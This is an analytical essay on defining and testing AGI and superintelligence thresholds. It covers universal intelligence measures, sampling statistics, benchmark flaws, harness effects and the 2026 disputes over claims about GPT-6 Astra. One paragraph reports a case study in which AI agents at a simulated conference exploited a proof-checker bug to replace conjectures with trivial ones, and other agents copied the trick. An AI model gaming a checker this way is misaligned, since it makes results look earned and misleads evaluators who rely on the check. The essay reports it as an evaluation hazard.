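Genewein and colleagues are more confident when the copies are also fast. They find it hard to argue against counting millions or billions of human-level systems as ASI if each runs orders of magnitude faster than a person. An evaluator who tested one copy at normal speed would rate it human-level and might badly underestimate what its owner could do with many fast copies. A rating at this end of the scale should therefore include the number of copies, their speed and how long they ran.

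Bostrom also distinguishes what a superintelligence can do directly from what it can do indirectly, by first building another kind. A million copies of a system might eventually design a quality superintelligence, so in the long run all three forms could do the same things. A threshold would be nearly useless if it credited a system with everything its successors might do. Genewein and colleagues don't let the human group build an ASI first, and it seems fair to apply the same rule to the system.

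### Intelligence without a human reference

The definitions so far all compare machines with people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who is now also at DeepMind, proposed a measure of intelligence that makes no such comparison. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

An environment here is anything an agent can interact with step by step. The agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. One example is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads up, and gets a reward when it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are strongly biased, an intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

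The score of an agent *π* is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

*E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce, subject to a limit on rewards. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment *μ*, which is at most 1. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

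The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about 1 in 1,000, and one with a 20-bit program about 1 in a million. Going from no reward to full reward in the 20-bit environment therefore raises an agent's score about as much as gaining a thousandth of the full reward in the 10-bit environment. Some weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments can't count equally in a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose to favour simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

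*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in the simpler ones almost completely determines the score. How true this is depends on the details, because there are so many complicated environments that their tiny weights can add up. But each task people care about has almost no effect on the score by itself. A realistic law firm would surely take far more than 1,000 bits to describe, and even 1,000 bits gives a weight of less than 1 in $10^{300}$.

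The weights also depend on the reference machine, the imaginary computer on which the programs run. One could design a machine that runs a chess game when the program is the single bit 0 and treats a program starting with 1 as ordinary code. Chess would then have a weight of one half, as much as everything else combined could have. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* points out that changing the machine changes each complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 20 bits still changes a weight by a factor of about a million. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions a suggestion by Legg and Hutter to limit the choice of machine, for example by using the smallest possible one.

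The result is a continuous scale from agents that earn almost no reward to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. The formula contains nothing about people, so it does not define a human level. Legg and Hutter allow the agent to be a human pushing buttons, so one could in principle mark the median adult's score on the scale. But that score would depend on the reference machine, and a system that scored slightly higher could still be worse than people at most human work. Genewein and colleagues use the scale only to support the general idea that intelligence continues well beyond the human range, and do not give a score for AGI or ASI.

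Nobody can calculate the score, because finding an environment's complexity would require ruling out every shorter program. There is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will eventually produce the right output or run forever. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) says the measure is more informative than a pass-or-fail test but unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

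### The best person in the sample

A practical substitute for "all humans" is the best person the evaluators can find. For most tasks this is a poor threshold, because the best score in a sample depends heavily on the sample's size. If 100 million people have some skill and the evaluators test 1,000 of them at random, then on average about 100,000 people will be better than the best person tested.

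If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 people will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 10,000 about 3.9 and the best of a million about 4.9. A system 3 standard deviations above the average has an 87 per cent chance of beating all of the 100 people but almost no chance of beating all of the 10,000, so whether it counts as "superhuman" could depend on the size of the study. Luck adds to the problem, because the top scorer in a sample is often a good performer who also had a good day.

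Beating the world chess champion is strong evidence that a system can beat everyone at chess, because millions of people play and decades of tournaments have identified the best of them. Few other skills have a world championship. There is no reliable way to find the best tax adviser or school timetabler alive, and the person who would be best at an unusual task may never have tried it.

### Contests, proofs and unsolved problems

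Above the human range, a test needs some other way to distinguish good performance from better performance. Genewein and colleagues suggest several, including contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Researchers already compare chess engines in this way. In the Elo rating system used in chess, a player who is *d* points ahead of an opponent has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

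where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives about 91 per cent. If program A is 400 points ahead of the human champion and program B is 400 points ahead of A, B's expected score against the champion is 99 per cent, even if they have never played. The scale has no ceiling, because better programs provide harder opponents.

Ratings can miss weaknesses that only some opponents exploit, such as the ones members of the public found in OpenAI Five. Contests also suit abilities that involve opponents, such as negotiation and computer security, better than they suit much of medicine and teaching. Genewein and colleagues leave open what a test of superhuman cooperation would look like.

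Another option is to set problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. One AI could multiply two very large prime numbers and give another the product to factor. The first AI would already have the answer, and it could make the next problem harder without human help. Data compression can also be used as a test. If one system stores a varied collection of data in fewer bits than another and can restore it exactly, it has found more of the patterns in the data. Evaluators can make this comparison without knowing the shortest possible version.

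Solving open problems is more direct evidence that a system has gone beyond what people have achieved. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. A correct proof is impressive if many good mathematicians have failed to find one for decades, but if nobody has seriously tried, it may show only that the system worked on a problem people had neglected. Even a system that solved every open problem in mathematics would have shown superhuman ability in only one field.

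Demis Hassabis's "true test" is whether an AI could come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. Evaluators could easily recognise the answer, but they would need a system that had not been trained on any later physics. Passing would be extraordinary, but it would not make the system superhuman in the sense of outperforming every individual, because it would only match Einstein on one task.

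Automatic checking can fail if the checker has a bug. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which AI agents at a simulated conference tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents quickly copied the trick, though some reported it and eventually staged a boycott. An expert can often tell when a human-level result looks wrong, but a system that produces proofs too hard for any human to follow may also find bugs that no human would notice.

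These methods can show that a system is superhuman at particular tasks, but Genewein and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to build a finite, practical benchmark for *general* superhuman intelligence. They call this the Evaluation Problem and think it could slow AI progress, since developers need a measure of success to improve a system.

### Work without a known right answer

Many important tasks, such as writing a novel, advising a government or deciding which research to fund, can't be scored by checking a proof or winning a game. People usually rely on human judgement to evaluate such work, and it isn't clear that humans can recognise work much better than the best they have seen. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that surprised expert commentators but proved highly effective. An equally unusual policy proposal might look like a mistake to every expert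 who read it.

For some of these tasks, evaluators can wait for the result. A forecast made today is easy to score next year. A system that predicted events more accurately than every human forecaster over thousands of questions would have a good claim to be superhuman at forecasting. Waiting works less well for a single large decision. If a government follows a system's economic plan for ten years, nobody can rerun those years with the best human plan to compare the results.

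In the arts, there may be no later outcome that shows whether a system has surpassed the best humans. Burnell and colleagues note that judgements of creative quality are highly subjective, especially when a work has entirely new features. Evaluators could run blind comparisons and count how often readers prefer the system's stories to those of the best human writers. But this would measure those readers' tastes, and a different group might prefer the human stories.

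Leaving out tasks whose results cannot be checked would make the threshold easier to test but weaken any claim that a system is better than people at virtually everything. An evaluator could report that a system is superhuman at the tasks with checkable results and list the others as unknown, but this evidence would not support declaring the system an ASI.

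## What makes a threshold measurable

Below the superhuman range, people can usually tell good work from bad. But two careful evaluators can test the same system and reach opposite verdicts, because a claim such as "performs at expert level across most cognitive work" can be read in many ways. Before the test, they need to settle any point they could disagree on without misreading the claim.

### What to settle before the test

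1. Task set. One evaluator might test contracts and computer code, and the other school timetables and replies to angry customers. All of these are cognitive work.
2. Reference group. One might compare the system with everyone who does such work, and the other only with people who have done it for ten years.
3. Aggregation rule. "Most" could mean 51 per cent of the tasks or 95 per cent, and some tasks could count for more than others.
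4. Success rate. A system that does a task well in six runs out of ten passes if one good run is enough, and fails if the evaluator wants nine.
5. Time and cost. The system might match experts in an hour for £5, or only after a week of computing for £50,000.
6. Tools and harness. The system might do well only with particular software around it, and the people might do better with a search engine.
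7. Who decides. Somebody has to mark the work, rule on disputed answers and announce the result. The developer has an obvious interest in all of this.

If a developer can choose among three task lists, three reference groups and three aggregation rules after seeing the results, it has 27 combinations to pick from. One of them may well give a favourable verdict even for a mediocre system.

The sixth item affects what the verdict applies to. Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their products work inside and the parts may be hard to separate. They admit that this awkwardly makes the intelligence credited to a model depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A threshold therefore applies to a model in a particular harness.

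The tools people use in the comparison also matter, and Morris and colleagues think the right ones may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would compare it with a person driving a modern car with AI safety features, since that is what it would replace.

### An expert threshold with numbers

Here is one way to make the claim testable. A named version of a system, in a named harness, is expert at computer-based work if it passes at least 87 of 100 tasks under these conditions:

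- An independent institute draws the tasks at random from a published list of kinds of work that people can finish at a computer within eight hours. Kinds of work that take up more of the country's working time are more likely to be drawn. Developers don't see the tasks in advance.
- For each task, the institute recruits 50 people with at least two years' paid experience of that work, and pays a bonus for good results.
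- Markers who don't know whether a person or the system did the work score it from 0 to 100.
- The system does each task ten times. It passes if at least eight of the runs each score higher than at least 45 of the 50 people.
- No run takes more than eight hours or costs more than the average participant's pay for the task.
- The system and the people have the same files, software and web access. The people may not use AI, and nobody helps the system once a run has started.
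- Serious errors, which the marking scheme defines, are no more common in the system's 1,000 runs than in the people's 5,000 attempts.
- The institute announces the result, and a panel that the developer did not appoint hears appeals.

The number 87 comes from requiring the system to be expert at 80 per cent of the whole list. A system that could pass exactly 80 per cent of the list would pass 87 or more of 100 random tasks about 5 per cent of the time, so a score of 87 is unlikely to be luck. If the average task takes four hours and people earn £50 an hour, the human attempts cost £1 million before bonuses and marking. An AI company could easily afford that, but few universities could.

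Sampling people adds another kind of luck. A consistent system at exactly the 90th percentile on every task would beat at least 45 of the 50 people on only about 62 of the 100 tasks, so it would fail. A system would need to be at about the 93rd percentile to have an even chance of passing. Demanding more certainty on each task makes this worse. Beating 29 people out of 29 would show with 95 per cent confidence that a system was above the 90th percentile on a task, but even a system at the 99th percentile on every task would do this on only about 75 of them.

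Writing the tasks may be harder than doing the statistics. O*NET, a US database of occupations, describes the tasks in hundreds of jobs, but a test also needs files, instructions and marking schemes. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) points out that suitable sets of real task examples don't exist for most jobs.

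The rewritten claim is also narrower than the original. It leaves out projects that take weeks, work done face to face, unpaid mental work and learning a job over several months. Evaluators could add some of these with more resources, but "most cognitive work" would still cover more than they could test.

### What the numbers cannot decide

The required share of 80 per cent and the acceptable 5 per cent risk of a false pass are judgements, and the pass mark of 87 is calculated from them statistically. The choice of two years' experience and the definition of a serious error are also judgements. Weighting tasks by working time suits a question about the economy, but somebody interested in the range of the human mind might give every kind of task equal weight. Somebody who wants to know what a system *can* do might drop the cost limit.

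Where to place the burden of proof is also a value judgement. With 100 tasks, a score of 87 or more supports the claim that the system is expert at 80 per cent of the list, and a score of 72 or less is evidence against it at the same level of confidence. Scores from 73 to 86 are inconclusive. If the system scores 80, a company that must pay a billion pounds when the threshold is met would say, correctly, that nobody has shown it has been met, while a regulator who must have safeguards ready by then might say, also correctly, that nobody has ruled it out.

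Aguilera Briones similarly distinguishes definitions by their purpose. A definition meant to trigger early protection can reasonably tolerate false alarms, but one meant to settle a public claim or a contract can't. A definition for forecasting needs to track measurable trends, while one for everyday discussion can stay vague. A threshold that suits one purpose may therefore not suit another.

### Scoring the definitions

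In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, which came out in June 2026, Aguilera Briones scores definitions of AGI on how well they can settle whether a system qualifies. He uses five criteria:

- Testability: could independent evaluators apply the definition and get the same result?
- Generality: does it require breadth across different fields that the claimant can't choose afterwards, or success on tasks the system was not prepared for?
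- Autonomy: does it state whether the system must act on its own? Either answer is fine, but silence isn't.
- Comparison: does it specify the people or other standard that the system must match?
- Stability: do old results still make sense after a revision?

He sorts definitions into families by what they measure and scores one example from each.

| Family | Example | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
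|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | His own composite | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic | OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of capability | Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychological tests | Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficient learning | Chollet and ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
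| No single definition | A critical position | Low | None | None | None | None |

He then applies the families to the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Based on evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the performance family could support that claim, and only with a favourable choice of tasks.

The criteria are sensible, but several of the scores are hard to accept. The performance family scores worst, and its example is a definition that Aguilera Briones openly assembled from common phrases, so nobody had a chance to defend it or make it more precise. The 87-out-of-100 threshold also measures task performance, yet under his rules it would score high on testability, autonomy and comparison, and on generality too if the published list covers enough fields. His assembled definition scores badly because it is vague, not because it measures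 performance.

He gives the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues a high testability score, which conflicts with his own rules. Under those rules, a definition should get only "partial" if its aggregation rule is underspecified, and he writes that this definition's aggregation rule is still discretionary when he explains its stability score. Two graders can also get different totals, because the questions aren't fixed.

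ARC-AGI's high score for testability is doubtful too. The benchmark produces a number, but it has no pass mark at which a system becomes AGI. The number can also depend on the harness, which the definition doesn't specify. Three months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. None of the five criteria specifically covers the harness or the success rate.

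Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the rules and did all the scoring. He acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other people would give the same scores. His table is therefore useful as a set of questions to ask about a definition, but weak evidence that one family of definitions is better than another.

A sixth part of Aguilera Briones's framework, which he doesn't score, is more convincing. It records who wrote a definition, what they stand to gain, who certifies the result, who can check or appeal it, and who can change the rule. One can look up these facts, and they can change while the definition stays the same. For example, OpenAI and Microsoft's agreement first let OpenAI declare AGI alone and later required a panel to verify the declaration. Aguilera Briones is careful not to treat an author's financial interest as proof that a definition is wrong.

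### Five ways a test can fail

Even a well-specified threshold can lead to the wrong verdict if the test is bad. The test may be contaminated, meaning that the system saw the questions or answers in training. Test items can also be flawed, so that correct answers count as wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests for the solutions, had both faults.

OpenAI published an audit of an AI coding benchmark in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4 per cent, or about 82 of them, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

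These faults can make each other worse. Suppose the tests for those 82 problems accept only the solutions their designers expected. A flawless programmer who solves them differently would score about 84 per cent on the whole set, while a model that had memorised the expected solutions could score 100. With a pass mark of 90 per cent, the programmer would fail and the model would pass. Keeping the tasks private would help prevent memorisation. Having skilled people try the tasks first would help find the broken ones, because a problem they all appear to get wrong is worth checking.

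A third kind of failure is saturation, when scores get so close to the maximum that the test can't distinguish between good systems. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5 per cent in March 2026 to 99.9 per cent in September, though the later score used a more helpful harness. METR's task suite has a similar limit at time horizons of about 16 hours.

A saturated test can still show that a system has met a low threshold, but it is little use for a higher one. Suppose a person at the 90th percentile answers 97 per cent of questions correctly on average, and a person at the 99th percentile answers 99 per cent correctly. On a 100-question test, the first person will score 99 or more about 19 per cent of the time, so a score of 99 doesn't reliably distinguish the two.

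A test can also be sound in every other way and still not measure the ability it is meant to, a problem researchers call weak construct validity. Chess is the classic example, because Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without having general intelligence.

A more recent worry concerns tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Psychologists designed these tests for people, who are unlikely to have read thousands of versions of them. Prunty and colleagues warn that a model may score well by recognising patterns from similar tests in its training data, yet do badly in an unfamiliar social situation.

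They also compare an ordinary benchmark score to the statement that a high jumper cleared 85 per cent of her jumps, which tells us little unless we know how high the bar was. They instead rate, on a scale from 0 to 5, how much each benchmark question demands of each of 18 mental capabilities, such as working memory. They then use a system's right and wrong answers to estimate the level of demand at which it starts to fail. They profiled six AI systems this way and asked 410 employees in six fields how much each capability mattered in their work.

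Rating questions by how much of each capability they require is a promising way to predict performance on untested tasks, but it doesn't yet give a threshold. A language model rates the questions, following rules that experts wrote. The designers set the levels partly by intuition about how many people could meet each demand, so level 5 means "few people could do this" but doesn't correspond to a measured percentile. Employees' answers about their jobs also show how important a capability is, but not how much of it the job needs. Suppose a system has memory at level 5 and vision at level 1, and a job gives them weights of 80 and 20 per cent. The weighted average is 4.2, which looks excellent, but the system will still fail if the job needs vision at level 3.

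Finally, the choice of harness can decide the result. If the pass mark for ARC-AGI-3 were 90 per cent, GPT-6 Astra would have passed with one harness and failed with another in September 2026. A shared harness makes models easier to compare. Letting developers choose their own shows more of what a system can do, but some of the credit may belong to the engineers who built the harness. The expert threshold above lets developers choose but limits the cost. It would be sensible to require developers to submit the harness before the institute draws the tasks, since they could otherwise build solutions into it.

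### The argument that no finite test is enough

Majumdar raises a deeper objection in *The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026), which would apply even to a test with none of these faults. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system is only ever good at some set of tasks, and it matters how often each task comes up. The tasks and their frequencies form a distribution.
2. A system is broad, relative to a distribution, if it reaches the required score on all but a small share *δ* of the tasks drawn from it.
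3. Every system does better at some tasks than at others. It is therefore broad relative to a distribution of tasks it does well, and not relative to a distribution of tasks it does badly.
4. Every real system fails at something. If that task becomes common enough, a system that was broad no longer is.
5. A finite test includes only some tasks, so it may miss the ones that the system fails.
6. So no finite test can certify that a system is general whatever the distribution, and calling a system AGI has no definite meaning until somebody specifies one.

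Breadth is only one of nine conditions in his definition of AGI, which also requires, for example, that experience with some tasks help with others. The argument needs only the breadth condition, because a system that isn't broad isn't AGI by this definition.

The first three steps are right, and they are a good reason to put the task set at the top of the list of things to settle. The fourth is also right, but Majumdar exaggerates it when he writes that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can overturn the verdict. Suppose the system currently fails a share *f* of tasks. The share of a failing task that one has to mix in to push it over the limit is

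$$\eta > \frac{\delta-f}{1-f}$$

If the limit is 10 per cent and the system fails 2 per cent of tasks, the task it fails must make up more than about 8 per cent of the new distribution to push it over the limit, which would be a big change in anybody's work. If the system already fails 9.9 per cent, just over 0.1 per cent is enough. Only systems very close to the limit are as fragile as he claims, and the same is true of a student who passes an exam by one mark.

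His proof of the fifth step has a similar gap. It compares a distribution that contains only tasks the system can do with one in which a failing task is more common than the limit allows. These are easy to tell apart with a large sample. If the limit is 10 per cent and the failing task makes up 11 per cent of the second distribution, a random sample of 100 tasks would not include it only about once in 100,000 tests.

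A better proof would use two distributions close to the limit. It would take about 240,000 tasks to distinguish a failure rate of 9.9 per cent from one of 10.1 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of error either way. No finite test can settle every borderline case, but this is true of any measurement and is usually handled by reporting a margin of error.

Majumdar also uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no computer program can examine the code of any possible program and always decide correctly whether that program has some non-trivial kind of behaviour. From this he concludes that no procedure can reliably certify AGI, including one that an AI runs on itself. But evaluators only need to test one system and know how likely they are to be wrong, which doesn't require a method that works for every possible program and never makes a mistake. If the list of tasks is finite and each has a time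 limit, they could in principle run the system on all of them.

### What sampling and new tasks can answer

Evaluators can specify a distribution of tasks and draw from it at random. If a system passes 100 out of 100 random tasks, they can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail less than 3 per cent of the whole distribution. This holds whether the distribution covers ten thousand tasks or a billion, just as a random opinion poll of a given size is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one.

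One of Majumdar's own theorems supports this reply. It limits the expected gap between a system's average score on *n* sampled tasks and its true average over the distribution:

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2I}{n}}$$

Here *I* measures how much the system has learned from those particular tasks. If it has learned nothing about them, *I* is zero and the test score is right on average. If it has learned one bit of information about a 100-task test, the bound allows the score to be off by up to 12 percentage points on average, and with ten bits by up to 37. These are upper limits and the real gap may be much smaller, but they show why keeping test tasks private is so important.

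Sampling doesn't help when the work itself changes. Morris and colleagues therefore propose a "living benchmark", with a procedure for creating and agreeing on new tasks. They accept that a system which passes might still fail at something nobody has tested, but argue that once a system has passed enough varied tasks, the remaining failures would be too specialised or unusual to matter in practice.

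They also point out that people don't perform consistently across all possible tasks either, though everyone counts them as generally intelligent. This answers the strictest form of the objection well. Majumdar shows that a system's lowest possible average score under any distribution is its score on its worst task. A standard that requires success under every distribution therefore requires success on every task, and no human could meet it.

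Even if this reply is right, a certificate would cover only the specified kind of work, and it would carry some risk of error. Someone whose work differs from the list couldn't rely on the certificate. Sampling would also miss rare but disastrous failures, and the claim that untested failures don't matter is weakest for these failures. A task that makes up a thousandth of the list has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing among 100 random tasks, even if failing it could kill someone.

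A living benchmark also makes results harder to compare over time. If the pass rate falls from 90 to 80 per cent after a revision, the new tasks may simply be harder. Aguilera Briones gives ARC-AGI only a partial score for stability for this reason. He praises how openly its designers replaced the first version with the second, but scores on the two aren't directly comparable. Evaluators could limit the problem by keeping some private tasks in every version and by testing older systems and new groups of people on each revision, but they would have to pay for a new human comparison each time.

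### Why passing is harder than failing

If a claim of full breadth means that a system can do *every* cognitive task people can typically do, one failure refutes it, but success at one task doesn't show that the system can do the others. A system that can't follow a recipe or remember a colleague's name from one day to the next doesn't have full breadth, even if it has won prizes in mathematics. Morris and colleagues apply this reasoning when they treat failures at ordinary tasks as ruling out a level.

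If a threshold requires a system to succeed at 80 per cent of the tasks on a list, one failure doesn't show that the system falls short. Critics would have to show that it fails more than a fifth of the tasks, and a collection of mistakes can't show that, because critics went looking for them. If a million people each try once to trip up a system that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, they will find about a thousand failures. A developer's collection of impressive demonstrations can't establish the success rate either, because the developer chose them.

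Success is usually better evidence than failure of whether a system can do a particular task. A system that solves an unfamiliar problem under controlled conditions was able to solve it, though one success doesn't show that it could do so reliably. If it fails, the instructions may have been unclear, the harness may have discarded information it needed, or the test may have rejected a correct answer. A fair counterexample therefore needs repeated attempts, a sound marking scheme and a serious effort to get the system to succeed. It also needs evidence that ordinary people can do the task under the same conditions.

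## The dispute over whether human-level intelligence has been reached

Some researchers and executives say AI has already crossed the threshold for AGI. Researchers published detailed arguments for this claim in two works, in 2023 and 2026. The executives who made the claim in September 2026 did not name a test. People on both sides use "human-level" loosely and rarely mean the 50th percentile of skilled adults.

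### The argument from generality

In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, argued that chatbots such as ChatGPT already had the most important property of AGI, which is generality. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A narrow system does only the tasks that its engineers had in mind.
2. A general system can also do tasks that nobody planned for.
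3. Language models can do this. A user can describe a new task in words, or give a few examples, and the model will often do it competently without further training.
4. Language models still make many mistakes, but so do people. A system that made none would be a superintelligence.
5. So language models are the first AGIs, though not very good ones.

One of their examples is asking for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". They compare the chatbots to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but general-purpose in a way earlier machines were not.

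This is a good argument that language models differ in kind from chess programs. It is a much weaker argument about depth, which is why Morris and colleagues place this view at the Emerging level. It also covers only information tasks that people can put into words and whose results they can measure, which excludes much of what people do at work. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves prefer a multidimensional scorecard to a yes-or-no verdict.

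Marcus (2023) replied within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. He described the claim as one of many premature ones, including Marvin Minsky's reported belief in the 1960s that a summer's work could solve computer vision. That history is a reason for caution, but it can't show what the chatbots of 2023 could do.

### The argument from equal standards

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a stronger claim in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026. Johnson, writing for the University of California, summarises their case, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes parts of it and collects philosophers' responses. The argument has four premises:

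1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
2. People have general intelligence, although nobody is perfect or good at everything and very few make revolutionary discoveries. Machines therefore don't need to meet those standards either.
3. We judge that other people are intelligent from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. The same kind of evidence should count for machines.
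4. By that kind of evidence, leading language models do better than most people. They converse well, reach gold-medal standard in academic olympiads and solve doctoral-level problems in several fields.

Chen and colleagues conclude that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models have it too. They sort the evidence into three tiers, ordinary conversation, expert performance and revolutionary breakthroughs, and think leading models have reached the first two. A March 2025 study supports the claim about conversation. Judges in it took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they chose the real people. The "expert" tier is a list of achievements with no reference group, so it isn't the same as the 90th percentile of skilled adults.

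The premise that general intelligence doesn't require perfection is hard to dispute, and it rules out some popular objections. One invented court case doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, since people misremember things too. But the rate of such errors still matters. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, measured how often models gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, among the questions they didn't get right. This hallucination rate was 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but without a human rate on the same questions, nobody can tell whether Astra does this more often than people do.

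The evidence in the fourth premise does not fit the definition in the first well. The definition requires the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and most of those are ordinary, such as remembering a colleague's preferences or learning a new job over several months. The evidence consists largely of tasks that few people can do.

### Whether the same behaviour is equally good evidence

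Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give a good reason to doubt that the same evidence should count equally for people and machines, much like Chollet's point about chess programs. A person who passes a law exam usually has many related skills, while a model may just have trained on very similar questions. Using the same test is fair only if the result predicts those related skills equally well for people and models.

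Tim Maudlin, a philosopher, goes further in the Daily Nous discussion. He imagines a giant look-up table that lists a suitable reply to anything a person could type. It would behave perfectly but have no intelligence, so behaviour alone can't define intelligence. Such a table is physically impossible, because there are about $10^{1477}$ possible messages of 1,000 characters in an alphabet of 30 symbols and only about $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin accepts this but considers the table's size irrelevant. He is right that good output doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. However, a system far too small to hold the table must produce its answers some other way, so its success on unfamiliar questions is still evidence of some ability.

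Maudlin also says that anyone who infers intelligence from behaviour should use everything they know about how that behaviour came about. This is a better argument than the table, and it supports the point about law exams. If we know that engineers trained a system to produce human-sounding text, we should be less confident that such text is evidence of anything beyond that training.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as comparable black boxes. Scientists don't fully understand how human minds work, but they know that language models learn by statistical prediction, and Vannacci thinks this explains what the models do without reference to intelligence. He would accept a claim of AGI only if a system's behaviour went beyond what its known mechanism could explain. This standard looks impossible to meet, since every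 machine's behaviour comes from its mechanism. It would also imply that people would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain.

*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, a theory of mind that identifies mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of. Someone who rejects functionalism can reject the conclusion while accepting every test result. But the look-up table would still meet a capability threshold, because a threshold concerns only what a system can do.

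### Whether the definition stayed the same

Two contributors to the Daily Nous discussion think the argument changes its definition of AGI. Daniel Story notes that Chen and colleagues first define AGI by comparison with humans and then call it anthropocentric bias to require a body. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive ability, a system without a body lacks an ability that nearly every human has. Will Conner objects to how Chen and colleagues treat autonomy when they compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Conner replies that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations, and that Chen and colleagues assume otherwise without showing it.

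In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the term "AGI". They say it originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including new ones, rather than success on fixed tests. This roughly matches Goertzel's early work, though other definitions of AGI have always been less demanding.

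The factual objections from Quattrociocchi and colleagues matter more. In one experiment, people and language models judged how reliable news sources were. The models often reached the same verdicts as people, but they stayed confident when the evidence was thin, while people often held back. The researchers present this as a difference in the underlying process. It is also a difference in performance, because overconfident judgements lead to bad decisions, and a test that scored confidence as well as accuracy would detect it.

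Other evidence in their reply is weaker. They cite an economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, and a report that few firms earn meaningful returns from it. Those figures depend on how firms use AI as well as on what it can do. Their statement that models struggle with long tasks also soon became outdated, at least for software, where METR estimated one model's time horizon at 16 hours or more by May 2026.

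### The announcements about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." A few days later, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Brockman wrote that the era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". That wording leaves open which of three successive models first crossed the threshold, so it gives little indication of where the threshold lies.

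Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that he credited Astra and promised 400,000 more of the chips that Nvidia sells. Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that Huang had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI had been achieved. At the time, he defined AGI as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, but Fortune (2026) points out that he didn't mention this definition in September.

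Both men have a commercial interest in the claim, which doesn't make it false. Brockman's view no longer affected Microsoft's licence, because the companies had removed AGI from their agreement in April.

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society, which runs a research conference on AGI, therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. It relied on results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain.

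The society also separates Astra's achievements from those of other OpenAI systems. A list that combined the best results of several systems would describe a system that nobody has built. For example, within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped formalise and check it.

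ARC Prize called Astra a step change but refused to call it AGI. It had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not raise its standard after seeing the result.

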